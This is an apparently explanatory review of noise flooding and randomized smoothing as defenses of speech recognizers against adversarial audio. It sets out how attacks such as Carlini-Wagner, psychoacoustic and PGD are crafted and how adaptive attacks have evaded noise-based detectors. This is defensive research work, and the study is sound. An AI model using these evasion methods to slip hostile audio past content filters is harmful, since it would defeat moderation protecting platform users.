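# Noise flooding and randomized smoothing as defenses for speech recognition

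## What is being attacked, and why might random noise help?

Noise flooding and randomized smoothing defend automatic speech recognition (ASR) models, which turn recordings into text, against adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker computes and adds to a recording so that the model outputs different words, although a listener notices little or nothing. Noise flooding adds increasing amounts of random noise to a recording until the output changes, and treats an early change as a sign of tampering. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the recording, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Researchers developed the ideas behind both defenses on image classifiers, and speech has proved a harder case.

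If an online platform transcribes uploads to filter out hateful content, attackers could get hateful speech past the filter or make harmless speech trigger it (Olivier and Raj, 2022, *There is more than one kind of robustness*).

### From sound to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second of sound, and anyone who can edit the file can change any of them. The simplest kind of recognizer, a keyword classifier, assigns that list one label from a small set. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) uses one such model, Speech Commands, which takes a one-second clip and chooses among words like "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". It picks the right label about 90% of the time.

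A full recognizer outputs a word sequence of any length. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the steps for DeepSpeech, a recognizer that many attack papers target. A preprocessing stage cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a description of its frequencies. A neural network then assigns every frame a probability for each letter, for the space and for a special "blank" symbol. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) links these frame-by-frame predictions to a text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so the frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". In encoder-decoder models such as OpenAI's Whisper, an encoder instead turns the recording into an internal representation, and a decoder produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far.

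For these defenses, the difference between a keyword classifier and a full recognizer matters more than the difference between CTC and encoder-decoder models. A keyword classifier outputs a single label, which either changes or doesn't. With a full recognizer, the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, and a little harmless noise can easily alter one word of a long transcript, so a change in the output is much less informative.

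### Counting errors and measuring loudness

The standard error measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER). It is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference.

Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, give a ten-word example. DeepSpeech transcribed a clean recording as "she had her dark suiting greacy wash water all year" (the odd spellings are the model's own). After they added random noise, the output was "she had yedark sutin greacy wash water all year". Taking the clean transcript as the reference, "suiting" became "sutin", which is one substitution, and "her dark" became "yedark", which is one substitution and one deletion. Three errors in ten words make a WER of 30%. A near miss like "sutin" counts as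 much as a completely unrelated word. WER can also exceed 100% when the model inserts extra words. Olivier and Raj measured 115% for one small Whisper model under attack.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of about 2% for Whisper and a current CTC model on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. A defense that raises the error rate on ordinary speech to 10% would therefore multiply the errors by five.

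The loudness of a disturbance relative to the speech is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Here x is the speech, δ is the perturbation, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. At 0 dB the two are equally large. At 20 dB the speech is 10 times larger in amplitude, and at 40 dB it is 100 times larger, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, estimate that people typically have trouble hearing a perturbation when this ratio is above 20 to 25 dB. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech and write the result as a negative number. Their −31 dB means the perturbation's peak is roughly 35 times smaller than the speech's.

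### Four attacks

Four attacks come up again and again in tests of these defenses.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked the keyword classifier with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It starts with copies of the clip, each with random changes to the low-order bits of some samples. A copy is more likely to become a parent if the classifier gives it a higher probability of being the attacker's chosen word. The algorithm mixes pairs of parents, adds a few random mutations and repeats the process for up to 500 rounds. The attack succeeded in 87% of attempts across 500 clips, with nine wrong target words per clip. Human listeners still reported the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

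Carlini and Wagner went after whole sentences. Their attack is targeted: it forces a transcript that the attacker chose in advance, and they counted a success only when every character matched. It uses gradients, which show how each sample of the audio should move to make the target sentence more likely, and it minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

where ℓ is small when the model outputs the target sentence t, and c sets how much success matters relative to quietness. A cap limits how loud δ may be. Whenever the attack finds a solution it lowers the cap and continues, until it finds no more. On DeepSpeech this worked for every one of the recording-and-target pairs they tried, at −31 dB on average and about an hour of computing per example.

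People could still hear those perturbations, so Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out to hide them in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They used masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Their psychoacoustic attack first finds a small perturbation in roughly the Carlini-Wagner way, then drops the loudness cap and penalizes only the part of the perturbation that rises above the speech's masking threshold. It succeeded on all 1,000 test sentences against Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recognizer. When asked about background noise, listeners reported hearing it in 23% of these attacks, 19% of clean clips and 66% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. SNR is therefore an imperfect guide to what people hear, because a masked perturbation can have a fair amount of energy and still go unnoticed.

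*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a maximum size for the perturbation δ, moves the audio a step in the direction that most increases the model's error, shrinks δ back to the allowed size if it has grown too large, and repeats. Speech researchers mostly run PGD as an untargeted attack, which is much easier than forcing a specific transcript because any wrong transcript counts, even gibberish.

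PGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, so researchers report the WER at a given SNR. Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works and nearly always succeed, so the SNR at which they succeed is more informative than whether they succeed. A defense is useful if it forces the attacker down from 40 dB to 10 dB.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. The Carlini-Wagner, psychoacoustic and PGD attacks all need this access. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and see the output, which is enough for the genetic attack as long as the model returns its label probabilities. A black-box attacker can also compute the perturbation on a similar public model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a new attack, computed on the small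 version of Whisper, that transfers to the tiny and large versions even with defenses in place. However, *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes transfer as highly dependent on the architectures involved.

An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. If the defense adds random noise, for instance, the attack can average gradients over many random draws. An attacker who knows every weight of the recognizer is still non-adaptive if they compute the perturbation as though no noise will be added. Defenses tend to look very good against that kind of attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defenses they examined by using attacks better fitted to each one, even though the defenses' inventors had already tested nearly all of them against some adaptive attack.

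The basic versions of all four attacks go into the recognizer as audio files. Attacking through a loudspeaker and microphone is harder, and Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically hear the attacks that work this way.

### Why noise might help

The case for noise rests on two observations. One is that recognizers cope with random noise far better than with crafted noise of the same size. Olivier and Raj's Whisper experiments make the point with these word error rates:

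| Whisper model | Clean speech | White noise at 0 dB | PGD at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

White noise as large as the speech does about as much damage as a crafted perturbation one hundredth of that size. This is largely because a one-second clip is a point in a space of 16,000 dimensions. Gaussian noise spreads over all of them, so typically only about 1/√16,000 of its length, less than 1%, lies along any single direction, while the attacker puts the whole perturbation into a harmful one. This makes noise usable as a defense, because the defender can add much more of it than the attacker did before ordinary speech becomes unrecognizable.

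The other observation is that random noise can destroy the attacker's result. Carlini and Wagner found that the target sentence in their own attack disappeared under random noise too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording. In the ten-word example from Dong and colleagues, an attack had changed the transcript to "this is an adversarial example", a WER of 100% against the clean output. With random noise added, the model returned "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer". The WER was still 60%, but the errors were ordinary mishearings and nothing remained of the attacker's sentence. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) applies the same idea to keyword classifiers, on the premise that it should generally take less noise to change the label of an attacked clip than the label of a normal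 one.

The usual explanation is that an attacked input sits close to a decision boundary, the border in input space where the model's answer changes. Attackers want quiet perturbations, so they stop as soon as they cross it. Cao and Gong checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017). They took an image of a zero, used a Carlini-Wagner attack to make the model classify it as each of the other nine digits, and sampled 10,000 random points in a small box around each attacked image. The model labelled most of those points zero.

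The region where the attack succeeds must be narrow or sharply curved near these points, because closeness to the border alone would not produce that majority. If the border were flat, random steps from a point just beyond it would lead back across slightly less than half the time, and most of the samples would keep a wrong label. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes a similar shape, also for images. It conjectures that common attacks find perturbations that overfit to the particular input, and that the best ones lie inside a thin cone.

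The weakness is that an attacker can keep going past the border. When Cao's attacker doubled the size of the perturbation, its success rate against a vote over random samples rose to as much as 64%, from under 20% for ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks. Tramèr and colleagues add that only minimal attacks end up near the border. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget and tends to produce wrong answers with abnormally high confidence. They then attacked the noise-based detector proposed by Roth and colleagues. They looked for images on which the model was wrong, about as confident as on an ordinary image, and stable under noise, and the detector caught none of them.

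Speech follows the same pattern, but attacks that survive noise are easier to hear. Carlini and Wagner made their perturbations survive random noise at −30 dB by making them about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude. Qin and colleagues saw something similar with echo. In simulated rooms, their inaudible attack never succeeded. A version computed over many random rooms succeeded more than 60% of the time, but every listener heard noise in it. Fragility under noise looks like a property of attacks tuned to be as quiet as possible, and I would not expect it of adversarial recordings in general. The realistic hope for a noise defense is to make a successful attack loud enough for people to notice.

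Defenders have used noise in three ways. Rajaratnam and Kalita measure how much noise a clip can take before its label changes, and flag clips whose labels change after only a little. Dong and colleagues add noise once and transcribe the result, hoping to recover the correct words. Randomized smoothing transcribes many noisy copies and takes a vote, which requires far more computation but provides a proof of robustness, at least for single labels.

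## Can the noise needed to change the output reveal an attack?

Rajaratnam and Kalita call the amount of noise at which the keyword classifier changes a clip's label the flooding score. The method needs no retraining or access to the classifier's weights, because it only runs the classifier repeatedly. They adapted the idea from pixel deflection, an image defense that scrambles small regions of a picture and relies on ordinary pictures withstanding this better than attacked ones.

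### Computing the score

The algorithm works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the clip and store the label. Set the noise limit ε to zero.
2. Raise ε by 50.
3. For every sample in the clip, draw a random whole number between −ε and ε, with all values equally likely.
4. Optionally, pass this noise through a band-pass filter, which keeps only the frequencies in a chosen band.
5. Add the noise to the original clip and run the classifier again.
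6. If the label is the same and ε is still below a preset maximum, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop. The current ε is the flooding score.

Samples in 16-bit audio range from −32,768 to 32,767, so each step of 50 raises the noise limit by about 0.15% of full scale. With a maximum of 2,000, a clip that never changes its label would take 40 noisy runs. Smaller steps would give a finer score but take more runs. The algorithm tries only one random draw of noise at each level, so the score depends partly on chance.

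Rajaratnam and Kalita computed these scores for a training set of adversarial and ordinary clips, then chose the threshold with the highest information gain. Knowing which side of this threshold a clip falls on leaves the least uncertainty about whether it is adversarial. The detector flags any new clip that scores below the threshold.

### Five frequency settings

Audio with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Rajaratnam and Kalita split this range into four equal bands and computed one score with noise in each band, plus a fifth with unfiltered noise. They reasoned that the attacker's perturbation is spread over all frequencies, while most of the information in speech is in the lower ones, so noise in different bands might reveal different things.

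The researchers tried several ways of combining the five scores. In majority voting, the detector flags a clip if at least three scores fall below their thresholds. Learned threshold voting instead requires four votes, the number that worked best on the training set. Both methods ignore how far each score is from its threshold and give every band equal weight. The remaining methods use decision trees, which classify a clip through a series of yes-or-no questions about its five scores. A random forest combines many such trees, while AdaBoost and XGBoost build trees one after another, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

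### Results on ten keywords

The experiment used the Speech Commands classifier and ten words. Rajaratnam and Kalita ran the genetic attack 20 times for each of the 90 pairs of a spoken word and a different target word. The classifier still labelled 128 of the 1,800 clips correctly, which left 1,672 successful attacks. They used 816 of these and 900 ordinary clips for training, and the other 856 and another 900 ordinary clips for testing.

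In the results below, precision is the share of flagged clips that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial clips that the detector flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last four rows show detectors from an earlier paper by Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita. These detectors alter a clip, for instance by compressing it, and check whether the label changes.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
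|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding, unfiltered | 89.8% | 93.1% | 0.914 |
| Flooding, 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 0.913 |
| Flooding, 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% | 0.905 |
| Flooding, 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% | 0.893 |
| Flooding, 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 0.865 |
| Flooding, majority vote | 88.0% | 93.6% | 0.907 |
| Flooding, learned vote | 90.8% | 92.2% | 0.915 |
| Flooding, random forest | 90.9% | 93.1% | 0.920 |
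| Flooding, AdaBoost | 90.3% | 94.2% | 0.922 |
| Flooding, XGBoost | 91.8% | 93.5% | 0.926 |
| Speex speech compression | 93.7% | 88.5% | 0.910 |
| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 0.886 |
| Preprocessing, majority vote | 96.1% | 88.1% | 0.919 |
| Preprocessing, learned vote | 93.5% | 91.2% | 0.924 |

The bands differ mostly in false alarms. Recall stays between 91.5% and 94.5%, but judging from the precision figures, the detector flagged about 12% of ordinary clips with noise in the lowest band and 19% with noise in the highest. Rajaratnam and Kalita attribute this to the concentration of speech information at low frequencies, though high-frequency noise could be expected to disturb the attack while sparing the speech. The classifier probably makes little use of the highest band, so noise there would have to be very loud to change any label, and the scores of attacked and ordinary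 clips would overlap more.

Combining the bands with XGBoost raised F1 only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.926, and majority voting did worse than unfiltered noise alone. The best preprocessing detector scored 0.924, a difference too small to mean much on a test set of this size. Flooding caught slightly more attacks, and preprocessing raised fewer false alarms.

### How many alarms would be real?

Nearly half the clips in this test were attacks, which makes precision look much better than it would in practice. The XGBoost detector caught 93.5% of 856 attacks, or about 800. If those made up 91.8% of its alarms, it raised about 872 alarms, and about 72 of them were false, which is 8% of the 900 ordinary clips.

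Now suppose that one clip in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 clips, 100 are attacks and the detector catches about 94 of them. It also flags 8% of the 99,900 honest clips, which is about 8,000. Only about 1% of the alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is the recall, f is the share of honest clips flagged, and b is the share of all clips that are hostile. For half the alarms to be real at this base rate, f would have to fall from 8% to about 0.1%.

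How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after flagging a clip. Rajaratnam and Kalita had automated telephone menus in mind, where the system could ask the caller to repeat the word. Asking one honest caller in twelve to do so is annoying but perhaps tolerable. Blocking the caller or sending every flagged clip to a human reviewer would be much harder to justify.

Even these figures come from favourable conditions. Rajaratnam and Kalita tested the detector on only one attack, which doesn't use gradients, and the detector's thresholds were learned from examples of that attack. The classifier had only ten words to choose from. They did not run an adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish security against more complex attacks. They also cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers got past ensembles of weak image defenses, so combining five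 frequency settings may add little protection.

An adaptive version of the genetic attack could rank its candidate clips by the target word's average probability under added noise. This would take more computation but would not need gradients through the detector.

### What happened to similar image detectors

Image researchers have run this kind of test. The detector that Roth and colleagues proposed is the closest relative of noise flooding, although it fixes the strength of the noise and measures how much the classifier's scores move. These scores, called logits, are the numbers the classifier computes for each class before it picks the highest. Write f_y for the logit of the predicted class and f_z for the logit of some other class. The detector estimates

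g(x) = E[(f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)) − (f_z(x) − f_y(x))]

where x is the image and E is an average over random noise η. A large positive value means that noise pushes the image towards class z, which is suspicious because z may be the true class. Roth and colleagues rescaled this value for each pair of classes, using its usual range on unmodified images, and flagged an image if the value for any z was above a threshold.

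On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the detector caught 99.1% of standard PGD attacks on the strongest of three networks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On the larger ImageNet collection, it caught at least 99.6% of these attacks on each of five networks and wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of clean images. Closeness to the decision boundary doesn't explain these results, because Roth and colleagues found that the clean images were on average slightly closer to the boundary than the attacked ones.

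Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and averaged the attack's objective over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection on the strongest network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. They considered this remarkably robust.

The attack was aimed at the wrong target, however. Tramèr and colleagues split g(x) into two parts:

s₁ = E[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)]  and  s₂ = f_y(x) − f_z(x)

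The term s₁ measures how far the rival class is ahead once noise is added, and s₂ measures how confident the classifier is without noise. For an ordinary image, the two roughly cancel out. Carlini-Wagner attacks stop near the boundary and so have a large s₁, while PGD attacks cause overconfident errors and so have a large s₂. Averaging over noise, known as Expectation over Transformation (EoT), reduces s₁ but does not stop s₂ from growing.

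Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed the attack's objective. They chose an ordinary image from another class and adjusted the attacked image until its logits matched those of the chosen image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. Adding EoT to the new objective reduced detection to zero.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently reached the same result. They computed the average logits of ordinary images in each class, with and without noise, and crafted attacked images whose logits resembled these averages in both conditions. The detector caught at most 2.2% of the attacks, even at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images.

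Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether a better detector could fix the problem. A small neural network trained on the imitation attacks caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 1.7% once the attacker adapted to it. For 25 rounds, they then generated new attacks against the detector and retrained it on them. The final version caught 83.1% of the original imitation attacks but only 2.9% of the new adaptive ones. They concluded that instability under noise is not a fundamental property of adversarial examples.

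Another image detector, published by Hu and colleagues in 2019, used two checks. It flagged an image if noise changed its class probabilities too much or if an attack needed too many steps to change its label. The second check was meant to catch attacks that had moved the image deep into the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

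These results cast doubt on noise flooding, which relies on the same instability. They also make it less likely that evading a noise-based detector will make an attack easier to notice. Tramèr and colleagues evaded Roth and colleagues' detector while staying within the original evaluation's perturbation limit of 8/255 of the pixel range. Speech may be different, since Carlini and Wagner had to make their attack louder for it to survive noise. But they were forcing the system to output whole sentences, which is harder than changing the output of a classifier that chooses among ten words.

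### What counts as a change in a sentence?

With a full recognizer, the first problem is deciding when to stop adding noise. The simplest rule is to stop as soon as the transcript changes at all, but long recordings would then get low flooding scores just because they are long, even if they were benign. If a certain amount of noise changes each word with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, a one-word output changes 2% of the time, a ten-word transcript 18% and a 25-word transcript 40%.

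*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) shows how easily ordinary background noise can introduce errors into a transcript. On 100 short English clips, the noise raised the WER of a transformer-based recognizer from 3.1% to 11.9% and the share of transcripts with at least one error from 20% to 44%.

A looser rule would stop adding noise only when the WER between the original and the noisy transcript passes some limit. This could work because noise may change an attacked transcript much more than a clean one. In the ten-word example from Dong and colleagues, noise changed the clean recording's transcript by 30%. In the attacked recording, it turned the attacker's five-word sentence into nine unrelated words, a WER of 180% relative to that sentence. A limit of 50% would separate the two recordings, whereas an exact-match rule would count both as changed.

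This rule suits targeted attacks, where noise removes the attacker's sentence and the transcript returns to something like the original. An untargeted attack may change only a few words, in which case there is no attacker's sentence to remove. The defender also has to choose the limit, and flooding scores computed under different rules aren't directly comparable.

### Noise flooding on full recognizers

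Pizarro and colleagues used noise flooding as a baseline for their detector, DistriBlock, which looks for unusual uncertainty in the probabilities a recognizer assigns to each piece of text. They tested seven recognizers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 ordinary clips of up to five seconds and 100 attacked clips for each type of attack.

Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked clip as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the seven recognizers. Temporal dependency, another baseline, checks whether the transcript of part of a recording agrees with the transcript of the whole. Kenansville is an untargeted attack that removes the weaker frequency components of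 a recording. The DistriBlock column shows its simplest version, which needs no adversarial examples for training.

| Attack | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Psychoacoustic | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Kenansville | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Genetic | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Noise flooding also works reasonably well on sentences when the attack is targeted, though both alternatives do better. It still detected Carlini-Wagner attacks well when the ordinary clips contained background noise, with an average AUROC of 0.95. This is surprising because one might expect noisy recordings to look more like attacks. One possible reason is that added noise changes a recording less when it is already noisy.

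Rajaratnam and Kalita's evidence for noise flooding came from the genetic attack, but here noise flooding detects that attack barely better than guessing. In their keyword experiment, the attack forced a chosen word, while the version for full recognizers was untargeted and changed only 18% to 44% of the words, depending on the recognizer. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that this version is hard to detect because it changes the text so little, and all the detectors they tried struggled with it.

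They also measured accuracy at fixed thresholds, aiming for at most 1% false alarms while catching at least half the attacks. For targeted attacks, noise flooding had an average accuracy of 85.0% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Half the clips in each test set were attacks, so it caught roughly 71% of them. If one clip in 1,000 were an attack, about 5% to 7% of alarms would be real. That is better than in the keyword experiment, but there would still be at least 13 false alarms for every real one. This estimate is rough because each test had only 100 ordinary clips, so a single clip changes the false-alarm rate by one percentage point. For untargeted attacks, accuracy was 64.8%, and the detector flagged 44% of ordinary clips.

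In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues tested twelve English recognizers, including Whisper models, against Carlini-Wagner and psychoacoustic attacks. Their new method, precision-varying prediction, compares a model's transcripts at different numerical precisions. Noise flooding had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 on the Whisper models, 0.89 to 0.91 on other transformers and 0.87 to 0.89 on CTC models. It beat precision-varying prediction on all the Whisper and other transformer models, but DistriBlock beat noise flooding on every model, with scores of 0.94 to 0.99.

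Noise flooding scored only 0.70 to 0.73 on recurrent encoder-decoder models. In the earlier tests, it scored 0.87 and 0.93 against Carlini-Wagner attacks on two English recognizers of the same general type, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the particular model or on how the experimenters set it up.

Noise flooding is also slow. On one CTC model, it took an average of 7.36 seconds per clip on a data-center graphics card, compared with 0.08 seconds for precision-varying prediction. In tests from its own paper, DistriBlock added about 0.02 seconds to normal transcription. A seven-second delay rules out most live uses, such as voice assistants, but could be acceptable for a platform that scans uploaded recordings.

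Pizarro and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that all existing detectors, including noise flooding, are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They tested adaptive attacks only on precision-varying prediction, DistriBlock and two combinations of them, so their claim about noise flooding is an inference, though the record of the image detectors makes it plausible.

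## Does adding randomness once restore the right transcript?

A detector can flag a recording, but it doesn't determine what to do with it next. Some defenders avoid this decision by adding randomness to every recording once and using the resulting transcript. This takes one run of the recognizer, while noise flooding can take dozens. Recognizers also handle random noise well. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) added random noise of up to 2% of the recording's peak, and the WER of Whisper's base model rose only from 5.3% to 6.1%.

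To work against a targeted attack, adding randomness once must remove the attacker's words and restore the speaker's. Researchers measure these with two word error rates (WERs). The target WER compares the output with the attacker's sentence and should be high, while the ground-truth WER compares it with what the speaker said and should be low. A high target WER alone proves little, because gibberish also produces one.

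### White noise on sound classifiers

Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, tried white noise on classifiers that label a clip with one of 41 sounds, such as a cello, a bus or a gunshot. They reused attacked clips from an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019), which covered five neural networks. The attacks had full access to the networks' weights and were very quiet, with average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB. Here is what happened when the researchers added noise, averaged over all networks and attacks:

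| SNR of the added noise | Attacked clips: wrong label stays | Attacked clips: true label returns | Attacked clips: another label appears | Clean clips: label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 81.0% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 40 dB | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 20 dB | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 13.3% |

Going from 40 dB to 20 dB defeated most of the remaining attacks, but the share of clips with the true label rose by only 10 percentage points, while the share with some other wrong label rose by 18. The noise had become loud enough to cause errors itself. In the earlier paper, white noise at 20 dB served as a baseline attack and changed the label in 21% of attempts.

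Results also differed widely from the averages, depending on the network and the type of attack. At 20 dB, the true label came back for 98% of attacked clips on one network and 59% on another. DeepFool, which looks for the shortest step across the decision boundary, produced wrong labels with an average confidence of only 0.35, and 16% of them survived noise at 40 dB. Untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks were about as quiet but reached a confidence of 0.71, and 44% of their labels survived. This fits the idea that noise mainly undoes attacks that stop just past the boundary. Confidence doesn't fully explain which labels survive, though, because another attack reached 0.98 and only 32% of its labels survived.

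Dong and colleagues later tested Gaussian noise on a keyword classifier under the genetic attack. The attack's success rate fell from 83.8% to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 95.0% to 90.8%. They did not report how often the noise restored the right word.

The attackers in both experiments knew nothing about the noise, and against such attackers the disturbance doesn't have to be random. Adding the echo of a large hall restored 67% of the true labels in Subramanian and colleagues' test. On the network that took raw audio, the best defense, lowering the sampling rate to 20,000 samples per second and raising it again, restored 98%.

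Randomness is supposed to help against an attacker who knows the defense. The attacker can build a fixed transformation into the attack exactly, but can't know in advance which noise the defender will draw. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) had already averaged their attack over random Gaussian noise for a different reason, to make it survive background noise and recording equipment.

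### Noise in the shape of the attack

White noise is poorly suited to psychoacoustic attacks, which hide their perturbation under loud parts of the speech. It is equally strong at all frequencies, so noise loud enough to disturb a perturbation under a loud vowel also drowns out faint speech at other frequencies. Noise proportional to the masking threshold avoids this. The threshold limits how large a perturbation the attacker can hide, so the defender adds loud noise only where a large perturbation could be hidden.

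Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, built a defense on this idea. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and computed the masking threshold θ for each window and frequency, using the same method as the attack. They then drew a random value

δ = max(0, N(3kθ, (kθ)²))

and added it to the strength of the sound at that frequency. N(3kθ, (kθ)²) is a Gaussian with mean 3kθ and standard deviation kθ, and k sets the overall noise level. With k = 1/6, nearly all values lie between 0 and θ, which is the range where the attacker can hide a perturbation.

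They tested the defense on the Lingvo recognizer against the psychoacoustic attack by Qin and colleagues, and compared it with MP3 compression and with rounding every sample to a multiple of 256:

| Defense | Target WER | Ground-truth WER, attacked speech | WER, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 132.4% | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| Rounding | 134.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| Proportional noise | 135.3% | 19.4% | 3.1% |

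All three removed the attacker's sentence. Proportional noise damaged clean speech the least but was the worst at recovering the original words, with about twice as many errors as rounding. The amount of noise also had to be right. Over a range of lower noise levels, both the target WER and the ground-truth WER were 100%, which Mendes and Hogan interpret as an empty transcript.

The attacker did not know about this defense either. Mendes and Hogan expected that an attacker who did would have to move the perturbation to frequencies where people could hear it, but they left testing this to future work. Their noise is also largely predictable. Its mean is three times its standard deviation, so about 90% of its energy comes from a fixed part that anyone can compute from the masking threshold. An adaptive attacker could account for that part exactly and average only over the rest.

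Fitting the noise to one attack can also backfire against another. In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) converted the audio into a mel spectrogram, which records loudness over time in frequency bands modelled on human hearing. They added Gaussian noise to the spectrogram, turned it back into audio with a neural network, and transcribed the result with DeepSpeech 2. They call this "mel domain noise flooding", but the method adds a fixed amount of noise and doesn't measure a flooding score.

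The shaped noise matched the frequencies where PGD attacks with a limit on their Euclidean size had put most of their energy. Against these attacks, it gave a WER of 52.4%, compared with 64.0% for noise spread evenly over the bands. But against a PGD attack with a limit on its largest sample, shaped noise gave a WER of 65.6%, compared with only 25.8% for even noise. Defenders rarely know which attack to expect, so this 39.8-point difference is a serious argument against shaping.

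Mehlman and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over five noisy runs. This raised the WER under the Euclidean attack from 52.4% to 63.3%, still well below the 87.9% without a defense. The defense raised the WER on clean speech from 11.0% to 16.0%.

### Recovering whole sentences

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, measured both error rates for plain Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. They tested DeepSpeech 2 (a CTC model) and a Transformer encoder-decoder from the Espresso toolkit, each on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They call the defense randomized smoothing but describe only adding noise, with no vote.

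| Condition | DeepSpeech 2 | DeepSpeech 2 with noise | Espresso | Espresso with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 10.9% | 20.9% | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| PGD, maximum size 0.001 | 46.4% | 31.3% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| PGD, maximum size 0.01 | 97.5% | 90.6% | 22.6% | 33.3% |
| Psychoacoustic attack, ground-truth WER | 102.4% | 98.8% | 102.6% | 103.0% |
| Psychoacoustic attack, target WER | 5.1% | 80.1% | 4.0% | 24.7% |

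On DeepSpeech 2, the noise largely removed the attacker's sentence from the transcript but did not restore the speaker's words. On Espresso, the attacker's sentence mostly remained. The attack on Espresso was much louder because its search began with a cap 75 times higher, which probably explains why the noise had less effect on it. Under these two PGD attacks, Espresso made more errors with the noise than without it.

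Part of the problem was that neither recognizer had been trained on noisy speech. Noise-augmented training reduced the WER on clean speech with added noise to 14.7% for DeepSpeech 2 and 5.6% for Espresso. But under the psychoacoustic attack, the ground-truth WER was still 97% or more.

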